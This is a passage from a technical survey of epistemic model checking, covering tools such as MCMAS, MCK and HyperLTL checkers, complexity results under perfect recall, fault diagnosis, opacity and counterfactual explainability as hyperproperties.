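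MCMAS also has extensions for strategic ability, meaning what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a successor for such properties that reads a subset of ISPL. It took 21 seconds on a six-process scheduler, where an MCMAS extension took almost 17 hours, but the new tool has no knowledge operators.

### Adding faulty runs and leaving out redundant ones

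Raimondi and Lomuscio wrote their faulty receivers by hand, but Ezekiel and Lomuscio built a compiler that adds faults to an ISPL program automatically. The faults can invert a variable, leave it stuck at its current value, or set it at random. An extra agent, the fault injector, determines at the start of a run whether faults can occur, and then at each step whether one does. The user can check AG φ to see whether a property φ holds despite the faults, or AG(injected → AF φ) to see whether the system always recovers from them.

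They also propose AG(¬fault → φ) for examining only the correct behaviour of the modified system. If φ is about knowledge, this formula can fail even if φ was true throughout the original system. Suppose the fault makes the receiver acknowledge too early. On a run without faults, the sender gets a genuine acknowledgement, but it cannot see the fault injector's state and so cannot rule out that the acknowledgement was premature. It therefore no longer knows that the receiver has the bit. To find out what agents know when faults are impossible, the user has to check the original program.

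The opposite problem arises when a checker such as SPIN skips redundant orders of independent steps, because it may also skip some of the states an agent considers possible. Lomuscio and Penczek describe a version of this reduction that is safe for knowledge. Besides the usual conditions, it applies only to actions that don't change the local state of any agent whose knowledge the formula mentions, and only to formulas without "next".

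One test of the reduction used trains that share a tunnel. The specification is that whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is. For n trains, the reduced model has 3 + 4(n − 1) states and the full model has more than 2ⁿ⁺¹. With ten trains, that is 39 states compared with more than 2,048. In a second test, on the dining cryptographers, the reduction saved almost nothing for branching-time formulas but a substantial amount for linear-time ones, for which it has to meet fewer conditions.

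### Bounded model checking

BDDs can become too large even when a specification fails after only a few steps. Bounded model checking looks for short counterexamples without using BDDs. It translates the question of whether a counterexample of length k exists into a propositional formula and passes that to a SAT solver, which searches for variable values that make the formula true. If there are none, the checker increases k and tries again.

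Consider the specification AG((p ∧ q) → Kₐ p) in the six-state system. A counterexample must satisfy its negation:

EF(p ∧ q ∧ "a considers ¬p possible")

The propositional formula describes two paths of length k that both start in an initial state. The first must reach a state where p and q are true. The second must contain a state where p is false and agent a observes the same as in the state reached by the first. With k = 1, there is no solution, because q is still false after one step. With k = 2, one solution has s0, s1, s2 as the first path and t0, t1, t2 as the second. Agent a sees 0 in both s2 and t0, and p is false in t0, so the specification fails. The solution contains both runs the user needs to understand the failure.

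Each temporal or knowledge operator in the negated specification adds at least one path to the formula. The method works only for negations built from "on some path" and "considers possible", since finitely many short paths can establish such claims. If the solver finds no counterexample up to length k, a longer one may still exist, so the specification is confirmed only once k is large enough to cover the whole model.

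Lomuscio and Penczek report that VerICS, which uses this bounded method, handles state spaces of 10⁶ to 10⁵⁰ states, with k from roughly 10 to 40. These figures can't be compared with those for MCMAS, because a bounded search examines only the part of the model within k steps. VerICS also has an unbounded method, which uses a SAT solver to compute the same fixpoints as MCMAS and can handle the whole logic.

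### Knowledge of linear-time properties

In CTL every temporal operator needs a path quantifier, so a CTL-based checker cannot evaluate Kₐ F G p, "a knows that p will eventually become true and stay true". Su allows LTL formulas inside K. An agent then knows φ if φ is true on every run that continues from any state the agent cannot distinguish from the current one.

As described in the previous section, Su adds a variable for each temporal subformula, to mark where it is true. The rule for F pos2 is that the mark is on if pos2 is true now or the mark is on in the next state. Under this rule alone, if the carriage stayed at position 0 forever, the mark could still be on in every state, because the mark in each state would justify the mark in the state before it. Su excludes this false marking by considering only runs on which, infinitely often, the mark is off or pos2 is true. A fixpoint computation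 on BDDs can find the states on such runs.

The same construction gives a way to check all of CTL* with BDDs. It also extends to common knowledge, which Su computes as the largest set of reachable states where φ is true and every member of the group knows that the system is in the set.

### Belief, desire and intention from observations

Su and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs by adding a set of runs to the interpreted system. An agent believes φ if φ is true at every point of its belief runs where its local state is the same as now. Desire and intention are defined the same way, each with its own set of runs. If the belief runs are all the runs of the system, belief is the same as knowledge.

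If agent a is convinced that the system always takes run 2, then run 2 is its only belief run. That run and a's observation determine the links that make a wrongly believe ¬p at s0, so nobody has to draw them.

Every desired run must also be a belief run, so agents desire everything they believe. In Su and colleagues' example, a robot in a dirty room believes the room is dirty and desires to clean it. If it can see the dirt, it desires both that the room is dirty (D dirty) and that the room will eventually not be dirty (D F ¬dirty). Su and colleagues read Dφ as "the agent's goal implies φ", which makes this less strange, but Rao and Georgeff designed strong realism partly to avoid such side effects. Intended runs need not be desired or even believed possible, since an agent may carry out its plan and still fail.

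The tool can check these operators with little more than the procedure for knowledge. For belief, it replaces the reachable states of the whole system with those of a smaller program that generates only the belief runs. It does the same for desires and intentions. Su and colleagues tested a prototype on two robots that clean a 3 × 3 grid. Robot 1 initially believes that three squares are dirty, but one of them, (2,1), is clean.

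| Specification | Verdict | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whenever robot 1 believes that (3,3) is dirty, both robots eventually go there and clean it | true | 0.68 s |
| Whenever robot 1 is about to clean (3,3), it desires to continue the search eventually | true | 1.04 s |
| Robot 1 eventually cleans (2,1) once it intends to go there | false | 0.60 s |

The third specification fails because robot 1 finds that the square is already clean.

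This model is only partly grounded in Wooldridge's sense. The agent's observations come from the system, but someone has to write the programs that generate the belief, desire and intention runs. In the prototype, a robot's beliefs help determine which actions it takes, so a mistake in them can show up in its behaviour. The general definition does not require beliefs to affect actions.

An agent may also observe something that never happens on its belief runs. At s1 agent a sees a 1, which run 2 never produces, so the agent has no alternatives and believes everything, including contradictions. To fix this, Su and colleagues give each agent an ordered list of belief sets. The agent uses the first set that contains a point matching its current observation. If a's list is "run 2 only" followed by "both runs", it switches to the second set at s1 and correctly believes p. But at s2 it sees a 0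 again, which fits run 2, so it returns to the first set and to its false belief. To keep what it learned at s1, it would have to remember having seen the 1.

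## Agents that remember everything they have observed

Labelling states, as MCMAS does, fails under perfect recall, because an agent can know different things after two histories (finite beginnings of runs) that end in the same state. In the six-state system with the detour, where run 1 can pass through s1′ instead of s1, agent a knows p at s2 only if it saw a 1 on the way. Making a copy of s2 for every possible record of a's observations does not work in general, because the records keep growing, so there are infinitely many.

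A finite number of copies is enough, though. To evaluate what a knows, a checker needs only the set of states that the system could be in now, given a's record.

### The subset construction

The subset construction pairs each state with the set I of states that agent a still considers possible. When the system moves to a new state s′, the new set is

I′ = {states that can follow some state in I} ∩ {states that look like s′ to a}

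These are the pairs that the six-state system can reach, with and without the detour:

| Time | Without the detour | With the detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (s0, {s0, t0}), (t0, {s0, t0}) | (s0, {s0, t0}), (t0, {s0, t0}) |
| 1 | (s1, {s1}), (t1, {t1}) | (s1, {s1}), (s1′, {s1′, t1}), (t1, {s1′, t1}) |
| 2 onwards | (s2, {s2}), (t2, {t2}) | (s2, {s2}), (s2, {s2, t2}), (t2, {s2, t2}) |

Kₐ p is true in a pair if p is true in every state of the pair's set. In both versions, it is therefore true only in (s1, {s1}) and (s2, {s2}). With the detour, s2 has the two copies it needs, one where Kₐ p is true and one where it is false. The checker can now treat the pairs as states and Kₐ p as an ordinary label, and use any temporal procedure to check the rest of the formula.

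For asynchronous perfect recall, where a's record changes only when its observation does, the rule needs a small change. The set stays the same until a sees something new. Then it becomes the matching successors, plus every state the system could reach from them without a noticing. In the six-state system, a starts with {s0, t0, t1, t2} and keeps that set forever on run 2. (The construction in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* starts from the initial state alone, even in the asynchronous case. That must be a slip, since it leaves out states the system can reach unnoticed.)

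*Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) uses a puzzle about weighing coins to show how an agent gains knowledge by remembering. One of five coins is false and may be lighter or heavier than the rest, so there are ten possibilities at first. The agent has a balance and a sixth coin that it knows is genuine. It weighs coins 1 and 2 against 5 and 6, and the left side is lighter. This leaves three possibilities: coin 1 is light, coin 2 is light, or coin 5 is heavy. It then weighs coin 1 against coin 2. They balance, so coin 5 is heavy. An agent that remembered only the second weighing would still have six possibilities.

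The formula for the coin puzzle is too weak. It is true if some sequence of weighings leads to the agent knowing which coin is false, even if the choice of weighings depends on which coin that is. For example, if coin 1 is light, weighing it against coin 2 and then against coin 3 identifies it, even among a hundred coins. But no plan could find the false coin among a hundred in two weighings whichever coin it was, because two weighings have only nine possible results.

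A system with n states can have n·2^(n−1) pairs, or about ten million when n is twenty. A checker can avoid storing them all by guessing a violating run one step at a time, keeping only the current state, the current set (n bits) and its position in the automaton for the formula. Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden use this idea in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* to show that checking LTL with one agent's knowledge under perfect recall is in PSPACE, the same class as LTL alone.

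### Why a second agent needs sets of sets

Suppose a second agent, b, sees only the passing of steps, apart from a light that both agents see at the start and never again. The light is on if the system can take the detour and off if it cannot. Run 2 is possible whether the light is on or off.

In a run that goes through s1 to s2, the current state is s2, a's set is {s2} and b's set is {s2, t2}, whether the light was on or off. The formula K_b(p → Kₐ p) means "b knows that if the system took run 1, then a knows it did". It is true if the light was off, because agent a must have seen a 1 in run 1, but false if the light was on, because b cannot rule out that the system went through s1′. The state and both sets are the same in the two cases, so they are not enough to evaluate the formula.

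What b needs is a set of *pairs*, each with a state and the set that a would have there:

- Light off: (s2, {s2}) and (t2, {t2}).
- Light on: (s2, {s2}), (s2, {s2, t2}) and (t2, {s2, t2}).

A checker can evaluate formulas such as K_bKₐ p by using the subset construction twice. It first builds the pairs for a and labels them with Kₐ p. It then treats the pairs as the states of a new system, in which Kₐ p is a basic fact, and builds b's sets over them. A formula such as KₐK_bKₐ p requires using the construction a third time.

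The sizes grow very quickly. With six states, there are 192 pairs of an actual state and a set of states that contains it, and 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57, sets of such pairs.

Nesting operators of the *same* agent does not make model checking harder. Agent a has the same set of possibilities after all histories it cannot tell apart, so any formula starting with Kₐ has the same truth value on all of them. The complexity results therefore count alternation depth, which is one for a single operator and rises by one with each switch between agents, so Kₐ¬Kₐ p has depth one and K_bKₐ p has depth two.

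### Common knowledge and undecidability

In 1999, van der Meyden and Shilov proved that this growth is unavoidable in general. According to Engelhardt and colleagues' summary of the results, checking LTL with knowledge under synchronous perfect recall is decidable, but with two or more agents its complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of n, bounds it for all formulas. If the language also has common knowledge, the problem is undecidable.

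A Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, helps explain why. Suppose each history contains two rows of symbols, with one column per step. In some histories, the top row is the machine's tape at some moment and the bottom row is the tape one moment later. In others, the bottom row comes first. A finite system can ensure that the later row follows correctly from the earlier one, because each tape cell depends only on nearby cells a moment before. Agent a sees only the top row and agent b sees only the bottom row.

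Agent b cannot rule out a history with tapes 2 and 3 when the actual history has tapes 1 and 2. In the history with tapes 2 and 3, agent a cannot rule out one with tapes 3 and 4. A chain of such links follows the machine's whole computation, and common knowledge covers chains of any length. "It is common knowledge that the machine has not halted" is therefore false exactly when the machine halts without using more tape than the history has columns. Putting "always" in front makes the formula cover every amount of tape, so a program that could check it would solve the halting problem.

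The same picture explains why the operator "until", which is used to define "eventually" and "always", matters. A formula that has only "next" can describe only a fixed number of steps ahead, which limits the tape. Shilov and Garanina report that van der Meyden and Shilov found the problem to be PSPACE-complete for LTL with common knowledge but without "until". They also report that, in branching time, the problem has non-elementary complexity for CTL with knowledge and is undecidable for CTL with common knowledge. For the μ-calculus, the problem is already undecidable with ordinary knowledge operators for two agents, because a fixpoint can define common knowledge from them.

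A translation into a second-order logic first showed that model checking is decidable for CTL with knowledge, and Shilov, Garanina and Choe later gave a direct algorithm. *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) adapts the usual CTL labelling algorithm to this logic, and also proves that no algorithm can decide whether any system makes a given formula true. This strengthens Halpern and Vardi's case for checking models, because the corresponding theorem-proving problem for these agents is undecidable.

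### The exact costs

For two decades nobody knew the exact cost at a fixed alternation depth. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* settles this and tabulates the results for all the readings:

| Reading of knowledge | CTL | LTL and CTL* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observational, with or without common knowledge | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Clock, with or without common knowledge | in PSPACE, exact class open | PSPACE-complete |
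| Perfect recall, alternation depth k | complete for (k−1)-fold exponential space | complete for (k−1)-fold exponential space |
| Perfect recall, with common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable |

Here 0-fold exponential space is PSPACE, 1-fold is EXPSPACE (memory exponential in the size of the input), and each further level adds another exponential. The perfect-recall rows apply to both the synchronous and asynchronous versions.

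Under the observational reading, adding knowledge does not change the complexity class of model checking for CTL, LTL or CTL*. With perfect recall, CTL is no longer easier than LTL and CTL*, even at depth one. CTL* is no harder than CTL, although the best earlier algorithms for CTL* needed k-fold exponential time.

The upper bound comes from applying the subset construction k − 1 times and then searching the last layer without storing it. The lower bound comes from the puzzle of filling a grid with square tiles so that the colours of touching edges match. If the rows are long enough, solving this puzzle takes k-fold exponential space. A small system writes out a tiling cell by cell, and the formula has to express that each tile matches the one above it, which is an enormous number of steps away.

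The system cannot count that far, so it writes a column number in each cell. It can also mark two cells with tags that an agent cannot see. The agent considers every placement of the tags possible, so one knowledge operator covers all pairs of cells. The column numbers can also be too long to compare directly, so each of their bits is numbered too, and so on. With rows of 16 cells, for example, each cell has a four-bit number and each of those bits has a two-bit number. Each of the two agents sees a kind of tag that is hidden from the other, and each additional level of numbers requires one more alternation between the agents. For each k, a single fixed formula is enough for the proof.

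Even where model checking is PSPACE-complete both for LTL and for LTL with knowledge, the two differ in practice. For any fixed LTL formula, checking takes time linear in the size of the system. With knowledge added, Engelhardt and colleagues show that there is a fixed formula about one agent with perfect recall for which checking is PSPACE-hard in the size of the system, which is usually the larger part of the input.

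### The clock and a corrected proof

Under the clock reading, a checker needs only the set of states the system can be in after m steps. For the six-state system, this set is {s0, t0} at the start, {s1, t1} after one step and {s2, t2} at every later step. An agent's alternatives are the states in the current set that look the same to it as the actual state. The set is the same for every agent, so the checker needs no further layers for nested knowledge and can also handle common knowledge.

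*The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2011) announced that CTL with knowledge under this reading is PSPACE-complete. The conference version of the 2024 paper repeated this claim, but the journal version withdrew it. Van der Meyden confirmed that the proof shows only that the problem is hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each level corresponds to quantified Boolean formulas with a fixed number of switches between "for all" and "there exists", whereas PSPACE allows any number.

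In the construction, each Boolean variable has a cycle of states, and its truth value depends on whether the current position in the cycle is even or odd. If x has a cycle of length 3 and y a cycle of length 5, every combination of positions occurs within 15 steps, and so does every combination of truth values. An agent that sees only the clock considers all the cycles possible, so its knowledge operator can test all the variables at the same moment. Saying that a formula holds at some later step is then equivalent to saying that it holds for some combination of truth values.

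Switching between "for some" and "for all" requires longer cycles for the outer variables, with lengths that are products of several primes. For a formula Φ with k blocks of quantifiers, the size of the system is of order |Φ|^(2k+1). This is polynomial if k is fixed, but proving PSPACE-hardness requires formulas with unlimited k, for which the system becomes exponentially large. Nobody has yet found a proof that avoids this exponential growth, or a faster algorithm.

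### Cheaper cases with perfect recall

Some restrictions make perfect recall much cheaper because, as with the clock, all the agents can share one record.

One restriction is that agents never learn, meaning that if an agent cannot distinguish two runs at some point, it can never distinguish them later. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* proves that two histories then look the same to a synchronous agent exactly when they have the same length and their first states look the same. A checker therefore needs only one set for each initial state, which it updates without using observations. The problem drops from undecidable to PSPACE, even with common knowledge. For asynchronous agents that never learn, it is still open whether the problem with common knowledge is decidable.

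This restriction probably has few uses, however, because specifications about knowledge are usually about learning. Agent a in the six-state system learns which run it is on, and the receiver in the bit transmission problem learns the bit.

A more useful case is broadcast, where agents may have private information but communicate only by messages that everyone receives. Engelhardt and colleagues give as examples card games such as bridge, and processors that share a bus. For each initial state, the checker keeps the set of current states that fit everything broadcast so far. These sets are public, and an agent's private information only determines which parts of them apply to it. Checking LTL with knowledge and common knowledge is again in PSPACE.

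Restricting the formula can also help. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* studies formulas about knowledge and the past. Its upper bound on model checking time is polynomial in the size of the system for positive specifications and exponential for negative ones, regardless of how deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

Positive formulas take less computation to check. To refute KₐK_b p, a checker needs three histories of the same length. The first two must look the same to a, the second and third must look the same to b, and p must be false at the end of the third. The checker can search for them by moving through triples of states, of which there are only n³, without building any sets. But refuting a formula such as Kₐ¬K_b p requires a history in which b does know p, which three histories cannot establish.

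An engineer can also give an agent a limited memory, for example of its last w observations, and store that memory in the state. The observational reading is then correct for that agent, and MCMAS can check the resulting model. The model grows exponentially with w, but this may be acceptable for a short memory.

### MCK

MCK, which Peter Gammie and van der Meyden presented in 2004, is the main tool for these readings. It supports the observational and clock readings and both versions of perfect recall, so a user can check the same model under several readings and compare the results. It accepts both linear-time and branching-time formulas.

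The complexity results also apply to MCK. According to Engelhardt and colleagues, the tools that handle perfect recall severely restrict how a formula may combine knowledge with temporal operators. Huang and van der Meyden later gave BDD-based algorithms for all four readings in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, but again only for fragments of CTL* with knowledge.

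### Fault diagnosis and opacity

Many practical questions about perfect recall involve a single observer and no alternation. An engineer may want a monitor to detect a fault that its sensors cannot see directly. A security analyst may want an eavesdropper never to become certain that a secret event has happened, a property called opacity. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, express both as formulas about knowledge. Let f be a fault that agent a cannot see, and let "once f" mean that f is true now or was true earlier:

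- Diagnosis: G(f → F Kₐ once f). After a fault, a eventually knows that one has occurred.
- Diagnosis within D steps: the same formula, with "within D steps" in place of "eventually".
- Opacity, with f as the secret: G ¬Kₐ once f.

They compare three systems in which a can see two signals, p and r. Each system also has a run without a fault, on which p is on forever:

| What happens on a faulty run | Diagnosis | Diagnosis within D steps | Opacity |
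| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p stays on throughout | false | false for every D | true |
| p goes off for one step, at the fault | true | true even for D = 0 | false |
| p stays on for a while after the fault, then r replaces it for good | true | false for every D | false |

In the system where p stays on, agent a cannot tell a faulty run from the normal one, so it never learns of the fault. Where p goes off for a step, agent a knows about the fault at once and, with perfect recall, still knows after p comes back on. Under the observational reading, it would know only during that step. Where r replaces p, agent a always learns of the fault eventually, but the change may take arbitrarily long.

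A diagnoser is a rule that decides from the observations so far whether to sound an alarm. It must never give a false alarm, and the alarm must stay on from D steps after a fault onwards. Bollig and colleagues prove that such a rule exists exactly when the formula for diagnosis within D steps is true. In their proof, the rule is to sound the alarm when Kₐ once f is true, so an engineer can build the diagnoser from the observer's sets of possible states.

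With several observers, it may be enough for any one of them to detect the fault. The formula then has an "or" between their knowledge operators, and since these are not nested, the alternation depth is still one. In one example, a device runs a test when it starts. If the test succeeds, the device reports this on one of two channels, each with its own observer. If the test fails, the device reports nothing. After a success, the observer who gets the report knows that there was no fault. After a failure, neither observer ever learns of the fault, because each thinks the report may have gone to the other. If they combined their observations, they could detect the fault immediately.

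### Why the past makes knowledge harder

Checking LTL with knowledge is PSPACE-complete at alternation depth one. Bollig and colleagues prove that it becomes EXPSPACE-complete when formulas can also refer to the past.

The reason is that the set of possible current states no longer contains enough information. In their example, a system has three branches that all lead to the same state q and stay there. Agent a sees only r:

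| First step | What a has seen on reaching q | Does a know "once p"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | no r | no |
| neither p nor r | no r | no |
| p and r | r | yes |

In every case, agent a considers only state q possible. But if it has seen no r, it cannot tell whether p was true earlier. The observer must therefore keep pairs such as (q, p has occurred) and (q, p has not occurred).

For a longer formula, the second part of each pair is the state of an automaton that tracks all the formula's temporal subformulas. That automaton can have exponentially many states, so a set of pairs can take exponentially many bits to store. Without past operators, n bits are enough. The proof of the lower bound again uses a tiling puzzle with hidden tags, and it needs only one agent and one knowledge operator. It uses the past operators to find the tagged cells and compare their column numbers.

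The formulas for diagnosis and opacity are far from this worst case. Their only past-time expression is "once f", which an engineer can replace with one extra bit in the system's state that turns on at the first fault and stays on. The unbounded diagnosis formula and the opacity formula then contain no past operators, so checking them takes only polynomial space.

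## Expressing knowledge in logics that compare executions

Every tool covered so far that evaluates knowledge either has a K operator or needs a substitute for it. Another family of logics expresses knowledge without K, using formulas that name several runs and compare them directly. In these logics, "a knows p" becomes a statement about all the runs that look the same to a. Researchers developed them mainly for computer security, where many requirements concern more than one run.

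### Properties of sets of runs

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a property of a system's set of runs. One example is "the output is the same on every run", which two runs can violate together although neither violates it alone. Removing a run from a system can make a hyperproperty false, which cannot happen with an LTL property. It can also make false a statement that an agent does not know something.

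Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes HyperLTL, introduced in 2014, as a significant step towards a general logic for such properties. A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers over runs, ∀π ("for every run π") or ∃π ("for some run π"). An LTL formula follows, in which each fact carries the name of a run. The named runs advance together, so the formula always compares them at the same time. For example,

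∀π ∀π′. G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

means that agent a sees the same bits on every run. This is false in the six-state system, where only run 1 shows a 1.

### Knowledge at a fixed moment

Under synchronous perfect recall, a knows p at time m on run π if p is true at time m on every run with the same observations up to then. For m = 1, this is

∀π′. ((o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ X(o_π ↔ o_π′)) → X p_π′

If π is run 1, the left side excludes run 2, so the formula is true. If π is run 2, the formula is false because p is false on run 2. With ∃π in front, the formula means "on some run, a knows p at time 1".

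For ignorance, the second quantifier becomes ∃. "Initially, a does not know p" is

∀π ∃π′. (o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ ¬p_π′

No LTL or CTL formula can express this in general, as the deletion argument showed, but HyperLTL can because π′ may be any of the system's runs.

Some specifications about every moment are just as easy. "Whenever q is true, a knows p" becomes

∀π ∀π′. (q_π → p_π′) W ¬(o_π ↔ o_π′)

where W is the weak "until". The condition must hold until the observations first differ, after which π′ is no longer one of a's alternatives. This works because "at every moment" and "on every run" are both universal, so their order does not matter.

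### Why ignorance at every moment is harder

For "a never knows p", the order does matter. At each moment there must be a run that looks the same to a and on which p is false, and it may be a different run each time. But HyperLTL puts all its quantifiers first, so the obvious translation chooses one run for all moments:

∀π ∃π′. G((o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ ¬p_π′)

This is too strong. In the earlier system with two branches, agent a observes only the passing of steps, and p stops being true on one branch just as it becomes true on the other. Agent a never knows p, but p is true at some point on each branch, so the formula fails.

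Adding a second witness run fixes this example, but a system with a hundred runs may need a hundred witnesses, and no single formula has enough for every system. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that no other translation works either. Their example is the formula XF Kₐ ¬p, "at some moment after the start, a knows that p is false". If a observes only time, the formula means that at some later moment p is false on all runs.

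For each n, the proof uses two systems with n + 1 branches. In the first, at every later moment, p is true on at least one branch. The second differs only in that p is false in one more place, so that at one moment p is false on every branch. A formula of size less than n cannot refer to all the branches. Because the occurrences of p form a fractal pattern, the formula cannot distinguish the changed moment from nearby moments when p is true only on a branch it does not refer to. It therefore has the same truth value in both systems, although a's knowledge differs.

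The proof also covers HyperCTL*, which allows quantifiers after temporal operators. A run introduced later in a HyperCTL* formula must share its past with the current run, whereas the runs that agent a considers possible may have a different past.

Conversely, HyperLTL can express some properties that CTL* with knowledge cannot, so neither logic contains the other, even for finite systems. One such property is that there are two runs where p holds on the first up to some moment, fails on the second at that moment, and has the same value on both afterwards. The operator K selects runs by what an agent has observed and then evaluates each one separately, so it cannot compare two runs at every later moment.

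### Extensions that can express K

Bozzelli and colleagues extend HyperCTL* to express knowledge by adding past-time operators and a quantifier over all runs, whatever their past. Kₐ p, "agent a knows p", is translated as "p is true now on every run that has so far given a the same observations as the current run". The translation takes linear time and needs only two run variables. The extended logic can also express distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their observations.

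HyperQPTL instead adds quantifiers over propositions, which can mark a moment before the formula chooses a witness run. "a never knows p" becomes

∀π ∀r ∃π′. (r U (r ∧ XG ¬r)) → (G(r → (o_π ↔ o_π′)) ∧ F(r ∧ X ¬r ∧ ¬p_π′))

The left side selects the cases where r is true from the start through some moment and false afterwards. For each such r, the right side requires a run that matches a's observations while r is true and on which p is false at the last moment r is true. Since ∃π′ comes after ∀r, each moment can have its own witness. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2021) gives a general method for removing K this way.

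The negative result seems to conflict with an earlier theorem in *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013), which states that HyperCTL can express every formula of LTL with knowledge under synchronous perfect recall. Bozzelli and colleagues note that such a translation works under an extended semantics, where quantifiers over paths can simulate quantifiers over propositions.

A third logic, FO[<,E], is first-order logic with variables for *points*, each consisting of a run and a time. The formula x < y means that x comes before y on the same run, and E(x, y) means that x and y have the same time, possibly on different runs. Kₐ p at x translates to "p is true at every y with E(x, y) such that a's observations on the two runs have agreed up to that time". Comparing only the current observations gives the clock reading, and also dropping E gives the observational reading. FO[<,E] is strictly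 more expressive than both HyperLTL and LTL with knowledge, and strictly less expressive than HyperQPTL.

### Common knowledge as a set of runs

None of these extensions can express common knowledge, which depends on chains of indistinguishable runs of any length. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, introduce Hyper²LTL, which can also quantify over *sets* of runs. In this logic, φ is common knowledge on run π if there is a set X of runs such that:

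- π is in X;
- if a run is in X, so is every run that some agent in the group cannot tell apart from it;
- φ is true on every run in X.

It is enough to check the smallest set that meets the first two conditions.

In one example from the literature, a run begins with n letters, each a, b or c, and then repeats d forever. Agent 1 cannot distinguish b from c, and agent 2 cannot distinguish a from b. For n = 3 and a run that begins aaa, the smallest set grows one run at a time: aaa, aab, aac, abc, acc. All five begin with a, so it is common knowledge that the first letter is a, but not that the second is.

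Model checking for Hyper²LTL is undecidable, as it already is for LTL with perfect recall and common knowledge. Beutner and colleagues' tool, HySO, therefore approximates X. It builds a subset of X in rounds and uses automata learning to find a larger set that also meets the first two conditions. φ is common knowledge if it is true on every run in the larger set, and is not common knowledge if it is false on some run in the subset. The tool may never reach either result.

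In the example with letters, HySO needed 2n − 1 rounds to confirm that the first letter is common knowledge, which took 3.8 seconds for n = 10 and 103 seconds for n = 100. Another test used the muddy children puzzle, where children see each other's foreheads but not their own, and step forward once they know whether they are muddy. With four children, HySO took under three seconds to determine whether everyone's state was common knowledge after a given number of rounds. Everyone's state was common knowledge after four rounds but not after three.

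*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) avoids undecidability by checking finite recorded runs instead of a model. But the recorded runs may not include every run that an agent would have considered possible, so the agents can appear to have common knowledge they lack.

### Using hyperproperty checkers

To check knowledge with a HyperLTL tool, the user must first replace K as above. The basic algorithm then builds an automaton that reads all the named runs in parallel, and removes the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. For ∃π′, it combines the automaton with the system, so that π′ must be one of the system's runs, and then drops the labels of π′. It treats ∀π′ as ¬∃π′¬, which requires complementing the automaton. For a quantified proposition, it skips the combination with the system.

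Complementing an automaton can make it exponentially larger, but this step is necessary only where the quantifiers switch between ∀ and ∃. Formulas such as "whenever q is true, a knows p" have no switch, so the tool MCHyper can check them by running two copies of the system side by side in an ordinary model checker. A formula saying that a does not know p at a fixed moment has one switch. Each additional switch can add another exponential to the complexity, much as switching between agents does under perfect recall.

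*AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) presents the first complete checker for HyperLTL formulas with any number of quantifier alternations. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) reports that the checker's current version also accepts quantified propositions. AutoHyper can therefore in principle check any formula of LTL with knowledge under synchronous perfect recall, using the translation to HyperQPTL. HyperQB and HyperLasso are bounded checkers, so they generally cannot confirm that a property holds.

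OmegaHyper is Pacheco's rework of AutoHyper. In its main example, a program with three threads handles a secret three-bit PIN and produces a public result. The specification requires that for every run with a fair scheduler, some run with a different PIN ends with the same result. If this holds, someone who sees only the result cannot know the PIN.

OmegaHyper refutes this with a run that ends in 010, a result that only the PIN 001 can produce. The full model has 9,342 states when listed explicitly, but OmegaHyper needs only 731 because it stores the PIN and the choice of thread as conditions on transitions. On 120 benchmarks, it improved on earlier checkers of its kind, in some cases by orders of magnitude, but bounded tools handled larger systems when a short counterexample existed.

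### Explainability requirements

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses a hyperlogic to check whether agents can know *why* something happened. Finkbeiner and Siber define YLTL by adding counterfactuals to LTL with knowledge. The formula φ ◇→ₐ ψ means "if φ had been true, ψ might have been true", and its truth depends on the runs satisfying φ that are closest to the actual run. In their main example, one run is at least as close as another if every change it makes to the actual run also appears in the other.

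The example is a hiring system. In each round, an applicant chooses a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, and a recruiter chooses a preferred combination. The applicant gets an offer if the two match. The requirement, called Internal Counterfactual Explainability, is

G(¬offer → ⋁ Kₐ((α ∧ β) ◇→ₐ offer))

where ⋁ is an "or" over all pairs α, β of the applicant's attributes. After every rejection, there must be a pair that the applicant knows could have led to an offer.

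Suppose a woman applies for IT, but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. In the closest run where she applies for sales, she gets the offer. If she sees the recruiter's preference after the decision, that preference is the same in every run she considers possible, so she knows that applying for sales would have gotten her the offer. If she sees only the rejection, five of the six possible preferences remain. Any particular change to her application would match only one of them, so the requirement fails.

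As printed, the formula also fails at time 0 in both versions, because every run starts in a state where nobody has applied and no offer is possible. It should cover only rounds in which somebody applies.

In the version with hidden preferences, she still knows that *some* other application would have succeeded. To express this, the "or" must be inside K but outside the counterfactual. Finkbeiner and Siber put it inside the counterfactual, where it covers every possible application, including the one she made. The closest run is then the actual one, where she was rejected, so their weaker requirement fails after every rejection.

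Each agent can have its own measure of closeness. For instance, a modeller can exclude runs where the applicant's gender changes, so that explanations mention only what she could have done differently. Under this measure, the requirement fails if the recruiter wanted a man, even if the applicant sees that preference.

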